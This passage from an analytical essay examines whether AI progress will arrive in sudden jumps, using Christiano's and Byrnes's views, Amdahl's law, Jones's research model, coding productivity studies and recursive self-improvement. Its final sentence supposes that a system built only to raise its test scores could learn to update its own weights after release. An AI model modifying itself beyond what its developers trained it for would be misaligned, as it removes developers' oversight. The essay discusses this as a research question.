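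Christiano thinks AlphaGo is a poor guide to the future. Individual programmers had written most earlier Go programs, and progress sped up when a large laboratory joined in. Even then, he estimates that the jump was only a few years' progress. He expects the industry to have spent trillions on research by the time AI can transform the economy, which would leave few neglected areas where a large laboratory could produce a similar jump.

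Past method changes in AI give Christiano's view some support. According to Grace, AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that greatly improved image recognition, was only a few years ahead of a short trend. The gain from switching to transformers, extrapolated to 2017, equals about 2.7 years of compute growth, and the first reasoning models were probably six months to a year ahead of the trend on Epoch's index. But each of these changes improved performance on a task that many researchers were already working on, so they are weak evidence about a method that most of the field ignores.

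Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to agree on a bet but found it difficult. Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep early systems from adding much to economic output, and his view allows revenue from AI products to grow steadily until shortly before a system passes the threshold. Steady revenue growth, which Christiano predicts, is therefore only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

### Horses and cars

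In another discussion of Christiano's views, one critic noted that breeders had made horses about a quarter faster since the mid-nineteenth century, and argued that a forecaster who studied only horse breeding would have been completely wrong about transport. Christiano replied that there were plenty of bad cars long before there were good ones, so cars replaced horses slowly, though he said he didn't know the history well.

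To see how both could be right, suppose that moving goods by horse costs $1 a mile and gets 1% cheaper each year, while moving them by car costs $4 a mile and gets 15% cheaper each year.

| Year | Horse | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| 9 | $0.91 | $0.93 |
| 10 | $0.90 | $0.79 |
| 15 | $0.86 | $0.35 |

In Christiano's picture, a new method starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it and then makes progress faster. The car, for example, is the worse choice for nine years. In year 10 it becomes the better one, and the lowest available price falls by 14% instead of the usual 1%. Although the price doesn't leap, a horse dealer whose customers all choose the cheaper option would lose every sale within a year.

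AI Impacts' formula would score even this as a jump of about 14 years, because cars improve as much in one year as horses do in many. That may help explain another of Grace's findings. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

Suppose that cars can't be used for haulage until workers finish paving the roads in year 15. The lowest price then falls from $0.87 to $0.35 in a single year, which equals about 90 years of progress at the earlier rate. Cars improved no faster than before, but the unpaved roads kept their progress from affecting the market, as limited range did for planes. A jump like this happens only if the new method keeps improving in other ways while it can't meet some condition for its use, or while investors fail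 to notice that it can.

Another participant pointed out that a weak method attracts little money, so it may have easy gains left when it catches up. If investment doubled the car's rate of improvement to 30% a year starting in year 9, the price in year 14 would be $0.16 instead of $0.41. Christiano's argument is weaker for such methods, because investors don't smooth the progress of something they consider worthless.

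He guesses that, on a logarithmic scale, roughly 10% of progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps. Grace reports that large, robust jumps accounted for an average of 16% of progress in trends that AI Impacts had picked for being likely to jump, so his guess is plausible.

### Byrnes's case for a strong arrival

Steven Byrnes, whose argument against frozen weights came up in the previous section, expects a much larger jump than any in AI's history. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at working things out in almost every field. He expects superintelligence to require a different method, one that resembles the human brain's learning algorithm.

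Byrnes's main evidence that such a method exists is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he considers a more or less uniform learning system. The genome has only about 25,000 genes to specify the whole body, so the design of the brain can't be very complicated. Yet people with the same basic brain invented farming, science and computers, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which researchers haven't found.

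He then argues that early versions of the method will attract little attention. Language models become useful quickly because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, and no one would pay much for it until it could do something that language models can't. Byrnes thinks nearly all the difficult work would be done by then. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It is hard to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but taking it far beyond any human then requires little extra work.

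After the new method first does something impressive, he expects superintelligence to take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and two years at most. It might happen within one training run. He also expects the method to need about a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifteenth of Greenblatt's estimate of what a human brain does in a lifetime.

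Byrnes argues that for the change to be slower, something would have to hold the method back for years after it first became impressive, but not have stopped it from getting that far. He can't think what that would be. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when they could have appeared many years earlier, though his counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin.

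### Greenblatt's replies

Greenblatt argues that a brain-like method would be inefficient at first. The first version might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match the best experts. He estimates that this is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as the largest training runs. Researchers would then have to make the method 1,000 times more efficient to match the brain. He expects that somebody will use a huge cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research, and that this will happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

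He also doubts that a simple idea is quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but getting them to work as well as they do took years of research.

Greenblatt also argues that developers could mix the new method with language models and so get useful products from an early version. Byrnes thinks the mixture would do harm, because a person who hears something she doesn't understand asks what it means, whereas a system that imitates would learn to repeat it. Greenblatt replies that people do learn from one another's examples, and that AI could make better use of them than people can. Nobody can test this without the new method, but DeepMind did combine imitation and self-play when it trained the original AlphaGo.

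AlphaZero may support Byrnes's argument less well than he thinks. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled Go player to far beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. If training runs grew fivefold a year, a developer would wait between 2.1 and 3.5 years for that increase. Greenblatt expects the returns to be lower in practice, which would make the wait longer. But a developer that already had enough spare compute wouldn't have to wait.

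Another commenter argued from evolution that new methods arrive weak. Evolution proceeds by small steps, the commenter reasoned, so the brain's design must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. Someone replied that researchers are like people copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. The earlier engines it developed from all worked, but the copy might not move until the last piece is in place.

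Byrnes accepts that a brain-like system will work badly before it works well. He and Greenblatt disagree about how much work remains once it can do something that language models can't. Greenblatt still forecasts progress that is fast by most standards, taking between about six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade.

### Scaling a new method at once

How long that work takes depends partly on the compute already available. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander says that five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. He argues that developers wouldn't need to spend as long scaling up the next method, because any leading developer willing to bet on it could provide enough compute for a model the size of a human brain.

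Suppose researchers invent a method in small experiments of 10²⁰ FLOP each, and a developer immediately tries it at 10²⁶. At fivefold growth per year, that millionfold increase in compute would take about 8.6 years. A method that would once have improved in public for most of a decade could go from weak to strong in one training run.

Small experiments may also make a good method look bad. Suppose the scaling exponents are 0.05 for the old method and 0.06 for the new one, as in the earlier example, but the old method initially matches the new one with a tenth of the compute. The two methods perform equally when compute has grown 100,000-fold, and at 10 billion times the original compute the new method is ten times as efficient. Researchers with small budgets would see only the new method's initial disadvantage unless they measured the exponents.

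There are reasons to expect some delay. Like transformers, a new method would probably need fixes before it could use so much compute. If the first version is as inefficient as Greenblatt expects, it will need a huge cluster just to work, leaving little spare compute for a sudden increase.

AI Impacts makes a related point about running many copies of a new system. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying therefore only enlarges a jump that already exists. Similarly, spare compute for training helps a new method reach its potential sooner, so it produces a jump only if the method overtakes language models by a wide margin when scaled.

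### How soon the next method might come

Astral Codex Ten also estimates how long we might wait for such a method. It applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on, to the gap between two major advances.

Suppose the last advance came t₀ years ago and the next will come t years from now. If today is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap, the fraction already over, t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t), is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The chance of waiting longer than t years is therefore

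P(wait > t) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

The chance is one half when t equals t₀, so the median wait equals the time that has already passed. The advance has a 25% chance of coming within t₀ ÷ 3 years, since the chance of a longer wait is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t₀ ÷ 3), or 75%. Alexander dates the transformer to 2017 and modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, to 2010.

| Size of advance | Years since the last | 25% chance within | 50% within | 75% within |
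|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

The derivation confirms his figures, and he is right that needing a new method doesn't guarantee that powerful AI is far off. But the last column is just as important, because the same rule gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 years even for an advance like the transformer.

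The rule assumes that we know only how long it has been since the last advance, and it can be badly wrong at any particular moment. Alexander's last landmark before deep learning is the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, an early network with several layers. If the two count as advances of the same size, the rule would have given a median wait of 3 years in 1970, when the real wait was 40, and 40 years in 2007, when the real wait was 3.

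The choice of landmark matters just as much. His list also includes chain of thought, which he dates to 2024. If the missing method is only as big an advance as chain of thought, the median wait is two years.

Alexander thinks the true wait is probably shorter than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. If the number grows by 20% a year and the formula uses researcher-years instead of years, the median wait for an advance like the transformer falls from 9 years to about 3, and the 25% point falls from 3 years to about 16 months. This assumes that discoveries don't get harder, but Alexander says that in most fields the extra researchers roughly cancel out the extra difficulty.

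Another of his arguments is hard to reconcile with the rule. He says that large developers won't risk a new method while language models keep improving with scale, and will try the proposals they already have once that stops. If so, the date depends on when scaling stops working, and we can infer little about that from the time since 2017.

Byrnes says his brain-like method is probably 5 to 25 years away. Lindy's law, counting from the transformer, gives a 36% chance that an advance comes within 5 years and a 26% chance that it takes more than 25, so the two forecasts are compatible. But Alexander expects the new method to take over where language models stop and progress to continue at the same rate, while Byrnes expects the method to go far beyond them within two years. Lindy's law can't settle this disagreement, because it estimates only when a method will arrive.

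## How much a newly feasible task changes the whole

Even a method that works well from the start may change little if it can do only one part of a longer process. A firm might wait six weeks for approved accounts at year end, three while its bookkeeper closes the books and three while the auditor checks them. If an AI system closed the books ten times faster, the wait would fall to 3.3 weeks. Even if it closed them instantly, the firm would still wait three weeks for the auditor.

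### Amdahl's formula

Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work goes a times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ a)

For the firm's accounts, s is 0.5, so the speedup is 1.8 when a is 10 and can never exceed 2. Other values give:

| Share of the work (s) | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
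| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

A proportional speedup on tasks that AI already does raises a, but raising a soon stops helping unless s is close to 1. A newly feasible task raises s instead. This favours the view that large effects come from tasks becoming feasible, though the size of the effect depends heavily on what AI can already do.

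Suppose a process has ten tasks that each take a person ten days, and AI does each one 1,000 times faster. Handing the first task to AI cuts the total from 100 days to about 90. Handing over the last task cuts it from about 10 days to about two and a half hours, a hundredfold speedup.

But each task saves the same ten days. A firm that closes its accounts once a year gains no more from the last task than from the first. The hundredfold speedup is valuable only to someone who wants to repeat the process, which they could now do 3,650 times a year instead of 36. Research is the obvious example, because each result can suggest the next experiment.

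### When people fill the gaps

One argument for expecting AI's effects to build up smoothly is that people will do whatever AI can't. If an industry needs 100 tasks and AI can do 5 of them, people do the other 95. Later AI does 15 and people do 85. Work speeds up gradually, and AI never takes over all at once.

If a process has 100 equal tasks and AI speeds up each one it can do a thousandfold, Amdahl's formula shows how the gains grow. Raising the number of tasks AI can do from 5 to 15 makes the whole process about 12% faster. Going from 85 to 95 makes it three times faster, and the last five tasks make it another 50 times faster. Even if AI learned one task a month, the process would become 11 times faster in the last month. People can do the remaining tasks until AI learns them, but near the end their work takes up nearly all the time.

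The argument also depends on a person being able to do the missing part. An accountant can trace a payment that an AI system couldn't find, but nobody can supply a proof step that no mathematician knows how to make. Similarly, a plane with half the range needed to cross the Atlantic couldn't have left the rest of the trip to a ship if the crossing had to be fast.

Sometimes a person could do the step that AI can't, but not as often as the task requires. Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 customer requests overnight and needs a person for five minutes on each. That is more than 800 hours of work, so the firm can't offer the service overnight until AI can do that step too. Most office work is less demanding in this way, and the argument that AI progress has smooth effects is much stronger there.

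### Jones's model of research

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much AI could speed up research. His answer depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest. He combines the output r of each task into a rate of progress:

progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1 ÷ θ)

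The number θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. When θ is 1, the formula is an ordinary average, and a surplus on one task makes up for a shortage on another. When θ is −1, it is a harmonic mean, like Amdahl's formula, and small values dominate. If two tasks each have an output of 1 and one output then grows without limit, the harmonic mean rises from 1 but never exceeds 2.

Jones cites his own earlier estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which put θ at about −1 in the median field. Those estimates are based on differences between people in research teams, so they may not hold for machines.

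He also supposes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and spends it where it does most good, so his limit on the speedup is less severe than Amdahl's. Machines, buildings and materials take up about a third of research spending. If their share of the work became free and instant, Amdahl's formula would give a speedup of 1.5. But the laboratory could then move that third of its budget to the tasks that people do, increasing that work by another factor of 1.5 and bringing the maximum speedup to 2.25. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, because the others need things such as telescopes and buildings, the limit is 1.44.

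Progress can go much faster if machines also take over tasks from people. With θ at −1 and h as the share of today's human tasks that people still do, the limit is

maximum speedup = 1 ÷ (h × 2/3)²

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |
| 99% | 22,500 |

Taking over tasks isn't enough by itself, either. Suppose machines do half of all research tasks for a third of the money. If they took over the rest without getting any better, progress would again be only 2.25 times faster.

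Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress by a factor of ten. AI has to take over roughly half of human tasks to achieve this, however good it is at them. If it takes over 60% of tasks, machines would need to be about 100 times as productive as they are now. At 80%, they would need to be only about 10 times as productive. When more tasks become feasible for AI, it can therefore be much less capable at the others and still produce the same speedup.

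The model assumes, however, that people can already do every task. In the model, AI can replace a researcher but can't do something that no researcher could. When θ is zero or less, a single essential task with no output stops all progress, so the first method that could do that task would raise progress from zero. Neither Jones's limits nor AI Impacts' measure of jumps applies to that case.

Jones offers everyday evidence for strong bottlenecks. His computer takes a minute to do a calculation on a large data set that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly as much. He makes the same point about AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It is far better than earlier methods at one part of drug design but hasn't made drug design as a whole much faster.

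He expects a similar limit in the economy, where sectors that improve slowly hold back overall growth. Even so, if annual productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6%, people in 150 years would be about 50 times as well off as today, rather than about 15 times.

### How high the ceiling is

AI research may have weaker bottlenecks than most fields, or at least different ones. It depends on experiments, which need computing power. If developers had millions of AI researchers but no more chips, they might run out of ways to use the researchers.

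Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a standard formula from economics. If K is compute, L is intellectual labour by people and AI, and both start at 1, the pace of progress in AI software is

pace = (0.5 × K^θ + 0.5 × L^θ)^(1 ÷ θ)

Here θ again measures how strong the bottleneck is. The table keeps K at 1 and increases L.

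| Labour multiplied by | θ = −1 | θ = −0.2 | θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit |

The column for θ = −1 is Amdahl's formula with s = 0.5. Estimates of θ for other parts of the economy range from roughly −1.2 to −0.15. A figure for US manufacturing corresponds to −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about six. The ceiling is very sensitive to θ near zero, rising from about 100 at −0.15 to about 1,000 at −0.1.

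Forethought argues that θ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. Economists have usually estimated θ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and have measured the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of, and the estimates move closer to zero. AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks. Better algorithms also let a developer run more experiments on the same chips.

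That last argument depends on how informative small experiments are, and they might miss improvements that, like the switch to transformers, help mainly at large scale. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of experiments near that size has fallen without an obvious slowdown in progress. This is reasonable, though developers' own computing budgets grew throughout.

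Forethought also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, based partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited intellectual labour. This is an informed guess, and someone who accepted Jones's estimates would disagree. Forethought, which calls its work a rough note, gives a 10–40% chance that, despite limits on compute, better software will bring a gain equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute in under a year.

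### More code than software

Software companies provide some of the best data on bottlenecks, because their tools record every change. A programmer submits changes as a pull request, and colleagues usually review it before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

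AI probably caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compare developers with coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is 1.46 times as many pull requests. Most of that gain came as developers got more experience with the tools, and little came at first adoption. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They also describe the company as an unusually favourable case, with no limit on spending for AI tools.

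Reviewers had to check the extra code, but their number rose only 1.5-fold while the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The company coped mainly by having software do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterward, though that measure would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

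Amdahl's formula assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but this company changed the rest of its work within months. It got past its bottleneck partly by accepting less human checking, which a company that writes software for medical devices might not be able to do.

In a much larger study that followed work through to finished features, Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed records from more than 700 software companies up to March 2026, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). After companies began using AI agents, lines of code rose 30% and pull requests rose 23%, but the average pull request took 49% longer to merge. The rate at which companies completed whole features didn't change significantly. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* (2026) reports that the study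 also found no change in the size or complexity of tasks, which suggests that companies weren't completing larger features at the same rate.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same loss between stages. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Successive kinds of AI tool brought larger increases in commits, the individual changes that developers save. The total rise was 40% with tools that complete a line as the developer types, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work alone. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* gives figures at each stage for interactive agents:

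| Stage | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Software releases | 20% |

If we use lines of code to measure how much faster coding became, Amdahl's formula fits these figures when coding is about 19% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise the number of releases by only about 23%. This estimate is crude because AI may use more lines to do the same job.

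Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other. In Forethought's formula, this corresponds to a θ of −3 and, with equal weights, the ceiling would be 1.26, close to the result of the crude calculation above. Both figures apply to software development as it is now organised, which can change quickly, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied.

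### Work that nobody would have done

A pull request adds one to the count whether AI saved the developer a day or made work possible that would never have existed otherwise. Jarred Sumner's 11-day port of Bun, his program for running JavaScript, could be either kind of work. AI gave him a large speedup if he would otherwise have spent a year on the port, but it made the port feasible if he would otherwise never have started.

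Some results do suggest that people are doing new kinds of work. In the study by He and colleagues, managers had the largest gain, about 86%, and many of them had written little code before. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which examined code from 160,000 developers, suggests that programmers who use AI may move into new kinds of software more readily. It estimated an overall output gain of only 3.6%, but its data end in 2024, before most coding agents were released. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate rise in the number of new apps in four large app marketplaces, though total app use didn't rise. People may have made some apps that they couldn't have made before.

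We should expect roughly this when a price cut makes a task feasible. If a firm wouldn't pay $2,000 for a report, the report was worth less than $2,000 to it. When AI produces the report for $200, the firm gains less than $1,800, and perhaps almost nothing. A task that nobody could do at any price has no such limit on its value, because nobody had the chance to turn it down. The number of newly feasible tasks is therefore a poor guide to their effect unless we also know why people weren't doing them.

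### A test case in cyber security

In one cyber security case, general progress looked steady but its consequences seemed uneven. The AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that Claude Mythos Preview was near the trend on a general capability index. Yet it was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network.

However, the index averages many subjects, and Mythos Preview was well above AISI's earlier trend for short cyber tasks. Progress in cybersecurity may therefore not have been smooth even before the consequences appeared.

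Users also differ in how well they can do the steps a model can't. A skilled attacker could already take over where a weaker model got stuck, so a better model mostly saves them time. Someone without those skills gains little until the model can do every step, the threshold at which an entire attack becomes feasible for them.

Safety rules can also make gradual progress have sudden effects. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, with stricter safeguards at each. It first treated a model as "High" for cyber security in February 2026. In September, it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" and restricted the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Models just below and just above a threshold may be almost equally capable, but customers get very different access to them. A change of level is therefore good evidence that the consequences changed abruptly, but weak evidence that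 capability did.

Governments can react abruptly too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Trump administration had taken a hands-off approach to AI before it reacted to Mythos, and cites this as a reason to expect political limits on fast progress. Such restrictions are a bottleneck because they limit what people can do with a model, however capable it is.

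### Whether AI research can speed itself up

The last few tasks could matter most in AI research, because better AI can do more of the research that produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without more human researchers or more computing power for training. Automating all the research wouldn't guarantee this, because each discovery may be harder to make than the last.

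They measure capability on Epoch's index and multiply three numbers:

1. How much a given increase in research effort improves algorithms. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
2. How much one more point on the index raises research productivity. They have almost no direct evidence for this.
3. How many points a given improvement in algorithms adds. Here they use 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, or about 15 points for a tenfold gain.

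The loop sustains itself if the product is more than 1, which requires one extra point to raise research productivity by at least about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). Algorithms then become about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one more point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the productivity gain per point by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the older model hardly improved productivity. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, each point leads to about 0.6 of another, which leads to about a third of another, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points, including the first. AI research would progress faster, but the acceleration would die out without more people or chips.

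Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it comes from staff describing their own work. Programmers' productivity also matters less when research depends on experiments as well. Both points make a self-sustaining loop less likely.

But the 9% is an average over more than a year in which the tools improved greatly. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought all of it, the recent figure would be 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect of each point is probably rising.

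The threshold is uncertain too. The threefold yearly gain in algorithms covers only pre-training. If the gain across all stages of training is tenfold, as Anson Ho guesses, and research effort grows at the same rate as before, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. If research effort has instead been growing fivefold a year, with algorithms still improving threefold, the threshold rises to about 22%. Faster growth in effort is plausible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation identifies useful things to measure, but we can't yet use it to determine which side of the threshold AI research is on.

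Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. If training a model requires two processes and AI can improve only one of them, the other will come to account for nearly all the cost and progress will slow, much as in Amdahl's law. Some improvements, such as fitting a program more closely to its chips, also have a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI learns to do the remaining work.

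Compute may also limit the effect of better algorithms. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms help only if training runs are large enough to use them. Automated researchers might then discover several years' worth of improvements that developers couldn't use until they had more chips. New chips need data centers, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

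Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish between broad ability and the narrow ability to improve algorithms. AI learns most easily when a computer can check the result, such as whether a training program runs faster, so AI research could accelerate without making models much better at work like preparing year-end accounts. But narrow progress could lead to broad ability if a system built only to improve its test scores discovered a way to learn from little experience and update its own weights after release. It could then start learning work that nobody had been able to train it to do.
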